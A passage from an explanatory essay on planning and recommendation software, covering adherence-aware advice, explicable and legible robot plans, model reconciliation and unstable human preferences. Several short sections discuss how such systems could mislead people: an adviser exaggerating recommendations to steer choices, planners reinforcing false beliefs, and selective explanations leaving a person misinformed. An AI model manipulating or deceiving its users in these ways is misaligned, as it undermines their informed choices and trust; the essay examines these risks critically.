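Here x is 1 if a given salesperson gets a given customer, q is the customer's value, and c is the estimated value of keeping the customer's current salesperson. The last term, k, adds value for keeping an assignment that a sales leader deliberately made during the current round of planning. The weight γ sets how much those edits count. The penalties cover problems such as an uneven spread of opportunities between salespeople. Business rules can still lock an assignment completely.

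On the roster, where lower scores are better, the equivalent is to subtract a few points from any plan that keeps the manager's edit. A reward of 4 lowers her version's score from 10 to 6, which beats the original's 7, so Chen stays on nights. If Chen's dissatisfaction with that shift later rises from 5 to 9, her version scores 10 even with the reward, and the software goes back to the original. As with the penalty for breaking Chen's rest rule, how large the reward must be depends on everybody else's scores. The software also has no record of why she made the swap, so if the reason is Ben's childcare, she still needs a hard constraint.

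Wang and Turiel tested the system on data from an earlier planning round. It improved compliance with the assignment rules by 78% compared with the plan people had drawn up, and it spread opportunities slightly more evenly. But the test didn't simulate anyone editing a plan and solving again. In actual use, the plans the company adopted were also better than its previous ones on both measures, but this doesn't show how much the reward for keeping edits contributed. The solver took four hours in the historical test, so a sales leader who changed an assignment in the morning would have to wait until the afternoon to see the consequences.

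## Predict whether people will follow the plan

Ben can change the roster by staying at home, without the software a sales leader needs to edit an assignment. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want the model to predict how people will respond to a recommendation, and they judge the recommendation by what happens after that response. By that standard, the roster with a total of 7 may be worse than the one with a total of 10.

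Suppose an uncovered night adds 12 points to a roster's total. If Ben misses a third of his night shifts, each one he is assigned adds an average of 4 points, so the modeller can raise his score for nights from 6 to 10. The roster with him on nights now has an expected total of 11. The solver puts Chen on nights instead, for a total of 10, assuming Chen always turns up. Ben would keep the shift if he missed fewer than one night in four.

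### A shortcut with two instructions

A single adjusted score is enough for Ben because his absence affects only that night. Other plans have several steps, and a person who skips one can spoil the rest.

Suppose a driver's usual route, the main road, costs 10. A shortcut costs 6 if he also follows the next instruction, but 20 if he reverts to habit there and takes a wrong turning. The adherence level, θ, is the probability that a person follows a recommendation instead of their usual practice. Once the driver is on the shortcut, his expected cost is

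6θ + 20(1 − θ) = 20 − 14θ

This is below 10 only if θ is above 10/14, or about 0.71. He may also ignore the first instruction and stay on the main road, so the expected cost of recommending the shortcut is

θ(20 − 14θ) + 10(1 − θ)

| Adherence level | Expected cost once on the shortcut | Expected cost of recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17.2 | 11.44 |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 11.50 |
| 0.7 | 10.2 | 10.14 |
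| 0.8 | 8.8 | 9.04 |
| 0.9 | 7.4 | 7.66 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.00 |

At an adherence level of 0.5, the driver would do better with no advice. The recommendation does the most harm at an adherence level of about 0.36, where its cost is 11.79. A driver who ignores nearly all the advice is harmed less because he rarely leaves the main road.

### Putting adherence into the model

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) develops a general method for such problems. It models a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, such as the driver's position, and a set of actions available in each. For every state and action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state and the reward for reaching it. Neither depends on earlier states or actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy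 has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

In their model, the policy that people carry out is a mixture:

policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice

The software chooses the recommended policy that makes this mixture perform best. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. The modeller replaces each action with the action of recommending it. The probability of each next state is then θ times its probability under the recommended action, plus 1 − θ times its probability under usual practice. The expected rewards combine in the same way. Any standard method can solve the new problem, which always has a best policy that makes a single, non-random recommendation in each state.

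In the driver example, the software can work backwards. If θ is 0.5, the shortcut costs 13 on average from the second junction onwards. At the first junction, recommending the shortcut therefore costs 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5. Recommending the main road costs 10, so the software recommends the main road.

They also prove that, for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where the policy that would be best under perfect adherence does worse than usual practice by an arbitrarily large margin. Even rare departures can be enough. If the wrong turning cost 500 instead of 20, a driver who followed 99% of instructions would still do worse with the shortcut, at an expected cost of about 10.9. In medicine, the shortcut could be a new treatment that a doctor is willing to start but isn't used to managing.

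A recommendation that takes adherence into account can't do worse than usual practice, because the software can always recommend usual practice itself. This guarantee depends on the rest of the model being right, including the estimate of θ. (If the software is wrong about the roads, the driver's departures may improve the result.)

The framework doesn't require the modeller to know why people depart from the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the same recommendation is best whether departures are random and independent from one step to the next, or an opponent chooses them to do the most harm while keeping adherence at θ or above.

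If decisions don't affect one another, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients, and θ is the same for every recommendation, the best recommendation doesn't depend on θ and no adjustment is needed. Ben's roster is an exception because he follows some rosters more reliably than others. An extension of the framework covers such cases by letting θ vary with the state and the recommended action.

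### How much is at stake

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet measured how much return is lost by ignoring adherence in two simulated problems. In the first, an operator decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. If the operator normally never repairs it, the ordinary optimal policy remains the best recommendation as long as adherence is at least 0.88. Below that, recommending this policy can lose more than 13% of the achievable return. If the operator already repairs the machine once it breaks, the largest loss is about 4%, and only around 0.5% when adherence is above 0.35.

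The second problem is a simplified model of drug dosing. The ordinary optimal policy gives low doses to the healthiest patients and high doses to the sickest. Ignoring adherence loses up to 6.5% if the usual practice is always to give a low dose, less than 1% if it is always to give a medium dose, and almost nothing if it is always to give a high dose.

How much adherence matters therefore depends heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice. A hospital could run this kind of check before installing any software, as the paper recommends. Adherence is often far too low to ignore safely. The paper cites a World Health Organization estimate that puts long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness as low as 50%.

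### Boxes at Alibaba

The best evidence that this approach works outside a simulation comes from the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm told packing workers which items to put in which box and in what order, to fill the boxes as fully as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the departures increased packing time.

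The researchers distinguish two kinds of departure. In an information deviation, the worker uses information that the algorithm lacks to find a better solution. For example, the algorithm didn't account for items that can be folded or squashed, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or doesn't want to carry out the instructions exactly. An order that fits only in one precise arrangement may be so awkward to pack that the worker fetches a larger box.

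Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which orders workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those "targeted packages" in advance. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the change was to the recommended box size.

Suppose a worker needs 60 seconds to pack a tight box as instructed, but 90 seconds if she tries it, gives up and fetches a larger one. If packing the larger box from the start takes 65 seconds, recommending the larger box is faster on average whenever workers would abandon the tight one more than one time in six.

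In the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. The results for targeted packages were:

| | Original algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a larger box | 29.5% | 23.8% |
| Average packing time | – | 4.5% lower |

Random assignment makes it unlikely that easier orders or better workers explain the difference. The packing time is more informative than the switching rate, because some of the fall in switching may follow directly from the new instructions. If they specified a larger box from the start, workers had less reason to fetch another. The 4.5% saving applies only to the targeted packages, so it must have been smaller across the whole warehouse.

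The predictions were far from perfect. Under the original algorithm, workers used the recommended box size or a smaller one for about 705 of every 1,000 targeted packages, so if the new algorithm gave all 1,000 a larger box, most of the extra cardboard went to orders that didn't need it. Workers still switched 238 of every 1,000 to a larger box than the new algorithm recommended. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), a business-school article written before the study was published, projected that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

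The experiment supports the main claim of the fourth view, that a plan which looks worse on paper can work better once people have responded to it. But the researchers predicted departures and then adjusted the instructions, which is simpler than Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method of including adherence in the optimisation itself. Packing a box is also a single task, so the experiment provides little evidence about plans like the shortcut, where one skipped step ruins the next.

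### Learning how often people follow advice

A company with years of packing records can estimate how workers will respond, but a new system has no such data. If the manager can give a range for the adherence level θ, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that planning for the lowest value in the range gives the best guarantee. For a driver whose adherence is between 0.6 and 0.9, the software would plan for 0.6 and recommend the main road. If his true level is 0.9, he does 2.34 points worse per trip than if the software had planned for 0.9.

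Software can also estimate θ while it gives advice. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) estimates it as the share of past recommendations that the person followed. If the driver has followed six out of ten, the estimate is 0.6, and if he follows the next one, it rises to 7/11 (about 0.64). The software combines this estimate with Q-learning, a standard way of learning the long-run value of each action by trial and error. Faros and colleagues prove that the method converges on the best recommendations, but they assume that the driver's adherence never changes and that the software already knows his usual practice.

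*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows the adherence level to vary with the situation and the recommendation. Its software starts from the assumption that people follow every recommendation, then lowers its estimates when they don't. It therefore recommends the shortcut early on and stops only after the driver has ignored enough instructions. The software can also withhold advice. If each recommendation carries a small penalty for annoying the driver, the software gives one only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. At an adherence level of 0.8, recommending the shortcut saves 0.96 points on average, so a penalty of 1 per instruction would be enough to prevent the recommendation.

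Even a good estimate of θ may not be enough, because the cost of a recommendation also depends on what people do when they don't follow it. Suppose a driver who misses the second instruction on the shortcut turns round at once, for a total cost of 14 instead of 20. The shortcut is then worth recommending at any adherence level above 0.5. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the single adherence level with a probability for each action a person might take after each recommendation. The software learns the expected cost of each recommendation from records of past behaviour, after a separate system has added random noise to them to protect people's privacy. In simulations of one car following another, this method did better than advice that didn't account for compliance, but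 the drivers' responses were synthetic.

All these methods have trouble when the recommendation matches the person's habit. If the software recommends the main road and the driver takes it, he may have followed the advice or done what he always does. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call this a censorship problem. Suppose the software estimates θ at 0.6 and stops suggesting the shortcut. If the driver later becomes willing to follow nine instructions in ten, the software can detect the change only by occasionally suggesting the shortcut again. If θ is still 0.6, each such test makes the result 0.96 points worse on average.

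### When the advice changes adherence

A driver who gets lost on a recommended shortcut will probably be less willing to try the next one. Adherence depends on earlier advice, so the software can't treat it as a fixed number. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge this but suspect that including such effects would make complex problems impossible to solve. They also warn that a model based on one explanation for why people depart from advice, such as distrust, could be based on the wrong one.

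Later work includes these effects in smaller problems. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) models patients who get tired of treatment. The probability that a patient follows a recommendation is e^(−λx), where x measures how demanding the treatment has been so far and λ is higher for more burdensome recommendations. With λ at 0.5, the probability falls from 100% when x is 0 to 61% when x is 1 and 37% when x is 2. Following a recommendation raises x for a time, so it may be better to recommend something easy today if tomorrow's task is important.

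Following advice can also form a habit, which has the opposite effect. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, allow for both. With one available treatment, their model of a patient's capacity for engagement, x, is

next x = a x + b u + c d + noise

Here u is 1 if the software makes a recommendation and d is 1 if the patient follows it. The value of a determines how long past effects last. If b is negative, receiving a recommendation is itself a burden. If c is positive, following the advice makes the patient more likely to follow it again, and if c is negative, following it tires them. The software learns these values separately for each patient. The researchers require it to make some choices at random to guarantee that it can learn them. Random choices are also one way around the censorship problem.

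The researchers tested their planning method on synthetic patients based on data from a trial that encouraged office workers to sit less. Simple rules that didn't account for the future worked well enough for some types of patient, but planning ahead helped significantly for others. In the worst cases, the method's average shortfall was between a third and a half of the next-best method's.

Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*, reach a similar conclusion about trust. In their simulation, software advises construction workers to take a break when their health gets worse, and each worker follows the advice with a probability equal to their current trust in it. A planner that looked only two steps ahead avoided advising workers whose trust changed quickly, because a break would take up working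 time without improving their health much. A planner that looked far ahead kept advising them and gradually built up their trust.

This result depends on an odd assumption about trust. In the model, a worker's trust rises if their health is still poor after a recommendation, because the warning then looks justified, and falls if their health is good. Someone who takes a break and recovers well may therefore trust the software less. Real workers might react this way to a warning that seems unnecessary, but they might also be grateful for the rest. We can't learn from the simulation which reaction is more common.

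### Planning around bad habits

The most serious objection to the fourth view is that software that adapts to a habit may help preserve it. If a driver follows 60% of instructions, the software keeps recommending the main road, so he never practises the shortcut. Packing workers who always receive a roomy box for a difficult order may never learn to pack a tight one. The Alibaba experiment measured packing times and switching, but its published results don't show whether workers' skills changed.

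One reply is that the same model can show when a habit is worth changing. Suppose the software recommends the shortcut 20 times to a driver with an adherence level of 0.6. The total result is 19.2 points worse than if it had left him on the main road. If the practice raises his adherence to 0.9, he saves 2.34 points on every later trip and makes up the loss in nine trips. A planner that considers one trip at a time will never begin recommending the shortcut, but one with a longer horizon will if its model allows practice to improve adherence. If the driver gets lost several times and stops listening, however, the loss is never recovered, so this approach needs evidence that practice helps.

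Predicting people's reactions can also tempt an adviser to mislead them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) observes that people often move only part of the way from their first judgement towards the advice they receive, so an adviser can exaggerate its recommendation to bring the final decision closer to its own goal. If a driver who plans to leave at 8:30 always moves halfway towards the advice, a company that wants him to leave at 8:00 can tell him 7:30. He may listen less once he notices the exaggeration. The paper studies the case where the person also consults a personal AI and combines the two recommendations, so the first adviser must also predict what the personal AI will recommend.

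On the roster, the problem is fairness. The software takes Ben off nights because he often misses them, and gives them to Chen because he turns up. Chen gets his least favourite shift because he is reliable. Once he works that out, he has a reason to miss a few nights himself, so the plan could reduce the adherence it relied on.

The manager could avoid this by asking Ben why he stays at home. If he can't always find childcare, a babysitter would let him work the shift, and the roster could return to a total of 7. The manager couldn't find that solution from an adherence level of two thirds, which only predicts how often Ben will be absent.

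## Make plans that people can anticipate or understand

Ben can upset a roster because he helps carry it out, but people can also upset a plan that a machine carries out in front of them. A nurse who expects a delivery robot to turn left may step into its path when it turns right, or stop trusting it and fetch the medicine herself. Supporters of the fourth view in robotics and automated planning therefore want software to predict what people expect a plan to look like.

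*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort, but nobody who asks for a darker room expects it. A hard constraint would prevent this, but someone would have to think of it beforehand.

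### Two models of one robot

The planner needs two models of the same task. The system's model describes what the robot can do, what each action costs, the state of the building and the goal. The person's model of the system describes what somebody watching believes about those same things. Suppose a robot has to bring medicine to Ben's ward by one of three routes:

| Route | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in Ben's model |
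|---|---|---|
| Service lift | 10 | Closed: he thinks the lift is broken and the fire door beside it is locked |
| Courtyard | 10.5 | Closed: he thinks the gate is locked |
| Main corridor | 12 | 12 |

The robot's best plan is to take the lift, but Ben expects it to come along the corridor. The robot can either take the corridor or tell him why it is taking the lift.

An explicable plan is one close to what an observer expects the system to do. Zhang and colleagues have the planner choose a plan π to

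minimise cost(π) + α × distance(π, expected plan)

The system's model gives the cost of a plan, and the person's model gives the plan they expect. If both surprising routes count as a distance of 1 from the expected plan, the lift scores 10 + α and the corridor scores 12, so the robot takes the corridor when α is above 2. The robot can't just follow Ben's model, because people sometimes expect plans that are impossible or whose cost is far too high.

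### Scoring how surprising a plan is

One way to measure the distance between two plans is to count the actions they share, but this ignores order. A car that changes lanes and then signals performs the same actions as one that signals first, so the distance is 0, although other drivers would notice the difference. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) therefore add two measures in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*. One compares how each action prepares for the next, and the other compares the state of the world step by step. From these three measures, their software learns to predict what share of a plan's actions people will find explicable.

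Twenty licensed drivers scored 40 plans for a simulated car, and a model fitted to their scores accounted for 90% of the variation. In a more informative test, ten other people judged plans for 13 new driving problems. On every problem, their average rating was higher for the software's explicable plan than for the lowest-cost plan. The explicable plan had a higher cost in seven of the 13 problems.

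For a delivery robot, all eight explicable plans in the test had higher costs because the robot carried drinks and electronic devices on separate trips. The lowest-cost plans put them on the same tray, where a cup could tip over. Here the observers expected a sensible precaution that was missing from the robot's cost function, much as the salt limit was missing from Dantzig's diet.

Zhang and colleagues did without an explicit model of the observer. Their software learned from examples which task, if any, each action would seem to serve, and a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that seem to serve one. They tested this with a robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked the same, so a plan that avoided lifting the heavy ones could seem pointlessly long. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight towers:

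| | Cheapest plan | Explicable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that people could explain | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating out of 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

People's overall ratings broadly matched the share of actions they could explain, which supports using that share as a measure. But the researchers chose towers for which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in everyday use.

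### Correcting the person's model

The robot could also take the lift and explain why. Model reconciliation, in its precise form, means finding the smallest correction to the person's model that makes the chosen plan optimal there. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, write this as

minimise cost(E), subject to π being optimal in M + E

where M is the person's model and E is a set of corrections to it. Ben has three false beliefs, but the robot needs to correct only two of them, about the lift and the fire door. The gate doesn't matter, because the courtyard costs more than the lift even when it is open. (Explaining why several requests conflict is a different task, since it concerns what the user asked for.)

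The lift costs 10 and the corridor 12, so taking the expected route costs the robot 2 points. Explaining the lift is therefore better if the explanation costs less than 2. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, build this comparison into the planning itself. Their algorithm looks for a plan and an explanation that

minimise number of corrections + β × (cost of the plan − cost of the best plan)

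on condition that the plan is optimal in the person's corrected model. The weight β is the number of corrections that saving one point of cost is worth. This is how the three routes score:

| Route | Corrections | Extra cost | Score, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Courtyard | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | **1.5** | 3 |
| Corridor | 0 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 8 |

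When β is 1, the best choice is a third option, in which the robot tells Ben that the gate is open and takes the courtyard.

To find this answer, the algorithm searches through possible versions of Ben's model:

1. It starts with his model as it is. He expects the corridor, which scores 2.
2. It tries each correction by itself. If Ben learns that the gate is open, the courtyard becomes the best route in his model, for a score of 1.5. Correcting only the lift or only the fire door leaves that route closed, so he still expects the corridor, and the score rises to 3.
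3. It tries corrections in pairs. Once Ben knows about both the lift and the fire door, the lift becomes his best route, for a score of 2. It is also the robot's best route, so the search stops, because a longer explanation couldn't improve on it.
4. It returns the option with the lowest score so far, which is the courtyard.

Three false beliefs give only eight versions of the model, but 20 would give more than a million. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid searching through them by treating each explanation as an action in the plan, like opening a door or moving. The planner tracks what is true and what the observer believes at every step, so ordinary actions can also serve as explanations. For instance, if Ben sees the robot come out of the lift, nobody has to tell him that the lift works.

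### Explanations on a rescue map

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on people in a mock rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building had data on where rubble blocked the way, while its commander outside had a map from before the disaster.

In the first part, 22 people played the robot. Each explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants had no instruction to be brief, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly marked only the differences needed to show that the route was the best. People therefore seem to give minimal explanations when brevity matters, not by default. Many participants also added written comments. Some compared the route's cost with that of alternatives, which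 a list of corrections leaves out.

In the second part, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each route was the best or only workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation, with cash bonuses for high scores. People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly gave the right answer. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

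These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because "best" was the right answer whenever the explanation was complete. Somebody who always said "best" would have done well. The stronger evidence comes from a few maps where some people received an explanation that proved only that the route would work, and they generally noticed the difference. The increase in trust is harder to interpret, because there was no comparison group without explanations and the robot never proposed a route that failed.

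The study also shows that routes can be much worse when the robot conforms to the commander's expectations. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that were best on the commander's outdated map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. People still asked for an explanation of these routes about a third of the time. (The counts behind this figure are inconsistent, since the paper lists 447 routes but 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen 324.) The penalty for asking was only a quarter of the penalty for a wrong answer, which encouraged people to ask. But they may also have failed to spot the best route on their own map. Both methods assume that people can work out the best plan in their own model, and many can't when the map is complicated.

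### A ceiling on concessions

The weight α in the first formula is as hard to set as the manager's weight on the worst-off person. If it is too high, a robot may accept a very costly or dangerous plan just because people expect it. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) lets the modeller set a safety bound that expectations can't override. If the bound on cost is 11, for example, the robot can't take the corridor at 12, whatever Ben expects. His expectations can only affect whether it takes the lift or the courtyard.

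Several plans within the bound may be reasonable compromises, meaning that no other permitted plan is better in one model without being worse in the other. Hanni and colleagues give an exact method that finds all of these compromises and a faster one that finds a single compromise. They tested the approach in simulations and on a physical robot. The search used by Kulkarni and colleagues also has a cost limit, and it keeps looking for more explicable plans within that limit after finding the first.

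A bound on cost protects people only if the costs include the relevant dangers. If they leave out the risk of a spilled drink, the plan with one tray is still within the bound. People who work beside a moving robot also need physical safeguards. A robot that learns by trial and error may do something dangerous before it has learned what to avoid. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) proposes a method meant to keep the risk low during and after learning.

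### Plans that reveal their goal

An explicable plan is for an observer who already knows the goal. If Ben can't tell whether the robot is heading for his ward or Ana's, he needs a legible plan, whose actions distinguish its goal from the other possibilities, preferably early on. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, assume that observers expect a robot not to waste effort. For each possible goal g, they calculate

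R(g) = cost of the best plan for g ÷ cost of the best plan for g that includes the actions seen so far

They then give each goal a probability proportional to e^(R/τ), where a smaller τ means the observer draws firmer conclusions. Suppose the best route to either ward has a cost of 10. The robot's first few steps lie on the best route to Ben's ward, but taking them on the way to Ana's would bring the total cost to 20. R is then 10/10 = 1 for Ben's ward and 10/20 = 0.5 for Ana's. With τ at 0.25, an observer who started with no preference between the two is now 88% sure the robot is going to Ben's.

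The software has an ordinary planner produce up to 200 different plans for the true goal. It picks the one that identifies the goal best on average over all its steps, after subtracting a penalty for length. Tests on nine standard types of planning problem showed that the penalty is important:

| Penalty on length | Legibility compared with the optimal plan | Length compared with the optimal plan |
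|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| Low (0.01) | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| High (0.1) | 1.01 times | 1.00 times |

Without a penalty, plans for stacking blocks grew to about six times the optimal length, because repeating some actions made the goal clearer. In another type of problem, an observer who saw every action gained nothing from a legible plan.

Legibility can also conflict with explicability. In the paper's rescue example, the robot crosses obstacles to avoid rooms it isn't heading for. A commander who already knew the goal might find that route very strange. The observers in these tests were simulated, and Persiani and Hellström leave to future work the question of whether their model matches how people judge legibility.

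### Whose expectations?

All these methods need a model of what people expect. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati assume that the robot already has the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that people in factories and households usually have a clear idea of how to do a task, so a modeller can write their expectations down.

Their own survey only partly supports this reply. To build the observer's model for the simulated car, they asked the 20 drivers eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20 wanted it to signal before changing lanes. The researchers left two other questions out of the model because opinion was so divided, and used the majority's answer for the rest. The model therefore assumed that the car should always stay in the centre of its lane when not changing lanes, which was wrong for the four drivers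 who disagreed.

People also differ in how much explanation they want. In the 2018 rescue study, participants seemed to fall into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more often than the other. A value of β halfway between the two groups' preferences might suit neither, and Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning β separately for each person.

Expectations also change while people watch. In a study by Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, 60 people monitored an automated taxi that had to collect four guests. Distant guests paid double. The researchers said that it was early morning, so that people would expect light traffic, but the traffic was actually heavy. Each person saw one of three schedules, one guest at a time:

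| Schedule | Payoff | What people concluded about the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | 5.2 | Mixed answers |
| The one that people would expect in light traffic | −2.4 | Light |
| One that allows for people changing their minds | 4.2 | Heavy |

In the third schedule, the taxi collected the nearest of the distant guests first and then three who were close by. After seeing a few pick-ups, people worked out that the traffic was heavy, and the rest of the schedule made sense to them. This schedule lowered the taxi's payoff by one point, compared with 7.6 points for the schedule that followed people's first expectations. The method still needs a list of every model people might have in mind, which is easy to write for one fact about traffic but much harder for a hospital.

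### Correcting beliefs and exploiting them

The schedule that matched people's expectations also left them with a false belief about the traffic. Explicable planning has this problem in general, because the formula favours plans that match expectations whether or not those expectations are true. Zhang and colleagues point out that a planner could minimise their measures to produce plans that confuse an enemy. Kulkarni and colleagues mention a system that deceives people by reinforcing their mistakes.

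Model reconciliation looks safer because the search only moves the person's model towards the system's, so every correction is true as far as the system knows. But the system still chooses which corrections to give. When β is 1, the robot tells Ben about the gate and takes the courtyard. Ben then wrongly believes that this is the best route, because he hasn't heard about the lift. Chakraborti and colleagues have practical reasons for explaining only part of the difference. A rover on Mars has little capacity for sending messages, and a robot that displays every new ability after a software update may alarm the people around it.

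The 2018 study describes a stricter standard, the monotonic explanation, which stays valid whatever other plans the robot explains later. The lift route has such an explanation because no further fact would make another route better, but the courtyard route does not, since learning about the lift would invalidate any explanation for it.

In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn that systems able to manipulate people's mental models could lie to them, and that people may not realise that an apparently simple tool is modelling them. They say designers should build systems that understand people's beliefs but don't exploit them with intent to cause harm. The book also explains how to use these models to deceive adversaries.

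Good intentions are hard to check from outside, and none of the formulas above includes them. A designer could add a hard constraint that the robot's plan must still look best to Ben once he knows all the facts. This would rule out taking the courtyard and giving Ben only a partial explanation. It would also rule out the corridor, because the robot would be taking a worse route to match Ben's expectations without correcting his mistake.

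## Do people know what they want before they see a plan?

The robot can check whether Ben is right that the lift is broken, but his wishes are harder to check. If he scores the night shift 6 on Monday and 8 on Thursday, he may have changed his mind, answered carelessly, or never had a settled opinion. Software that asks people what they want before showing them a plan relies on their opinions being settled. Supporters of steering think people often form their opinions while they look at plans.

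The two claims make different predictions. If Ben's preferences exist before anyone asks and don't change, he should give the same answer whenever and however he is asked, and a model fitted to his answers this week should still fit them next week. If he works out his preferences as he answers, his answers should depend on how the software asks, and his early answers should predict his later ones poorly.

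Ben knew about his childcare problem all along, so it doesn't help to decide between these claims. Even if it comes up only when he sees a draft roster, that doesn't prove his preferences were unformed.

### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

Some evidence that the form of a question matters comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

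In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Nobody actually gambled. A student who prefers the safer bet should also ask more for it, but 127 of the students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, so the $16 prize raises the price they name. They have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

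They repeated the experiment with buying prices and then with real play. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), they took it to a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people, seven of them dealers by trade, played with their own money. These are the results for bets that favoured the player:

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, then priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, then priced the safer one higher |
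|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Students, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Casino players, real bets, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

People mostly made one kind of mistake, whereas carelessness should produce mistakes in both directions. The students in the first experiment also reported equally strong preferences whether they reversed them or not. Casino players might have asked high prices for risky bets because they wanted to keep playing them, so the game also included unfavourable bets, where that motive would have worked against the effect. When players chose the bet with the larger possible loss, they offered to pay more to get rid of it than to get rid of the other bet 76% of the time.

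In the experiment with real bets, students saw each pair three times and heard their earlier answers before the final round. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safer bet all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his prices and his choices. Asking him the same question again would not have revealed that his prices contradicted his choices.

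These experiments are strong evidence that people don't answer every question from the same stored values. A dissatisfaction score resembles a price, and a comparison of two rosters resembles a choice, so Ben's scores may favour one roster while he picks the other. But the results don't show that steering brings out truer preferences. Correcting a draft roster is another way of answering a question, and it may have its own bias, because a draft that puts Ben on nights gives him a starting point, as the $16 did.

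### The same question for two weeks

Researchers who want software to help allocate donated kidneys have proposed learning the rules from people's moral judgements. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those judgements stay the same over time. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs were repeated in every session, in a different layout each time.

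The larger of the two studies had 52 people with enough answers to analyse. They gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on three harder ones. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time when asked twice.

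On each of the harder pairs, participants took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair), so they weren't rushing. They changed their answers most when the two patients scored nearly the same under the weights the researchers had estimated for the participants.

That is a problem for preference elicitation, which learns most from such close calls. Even if a wrong answer matters very little to the manager because she finds two rosters almost equally good, it may decide whether Ben or Chen works nights, and both of them care about that. Boerstler and colleagues make the same point about the patients.

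They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| Simulated person who always follows the same rules | 88.6% |

Judging by the simulated person, more than half of the disagreement between one person's sessions would appear even if nobody changed their mind, because 60 answers don't determine a model very precisely. The small difference between the other two rows probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used only one session each.

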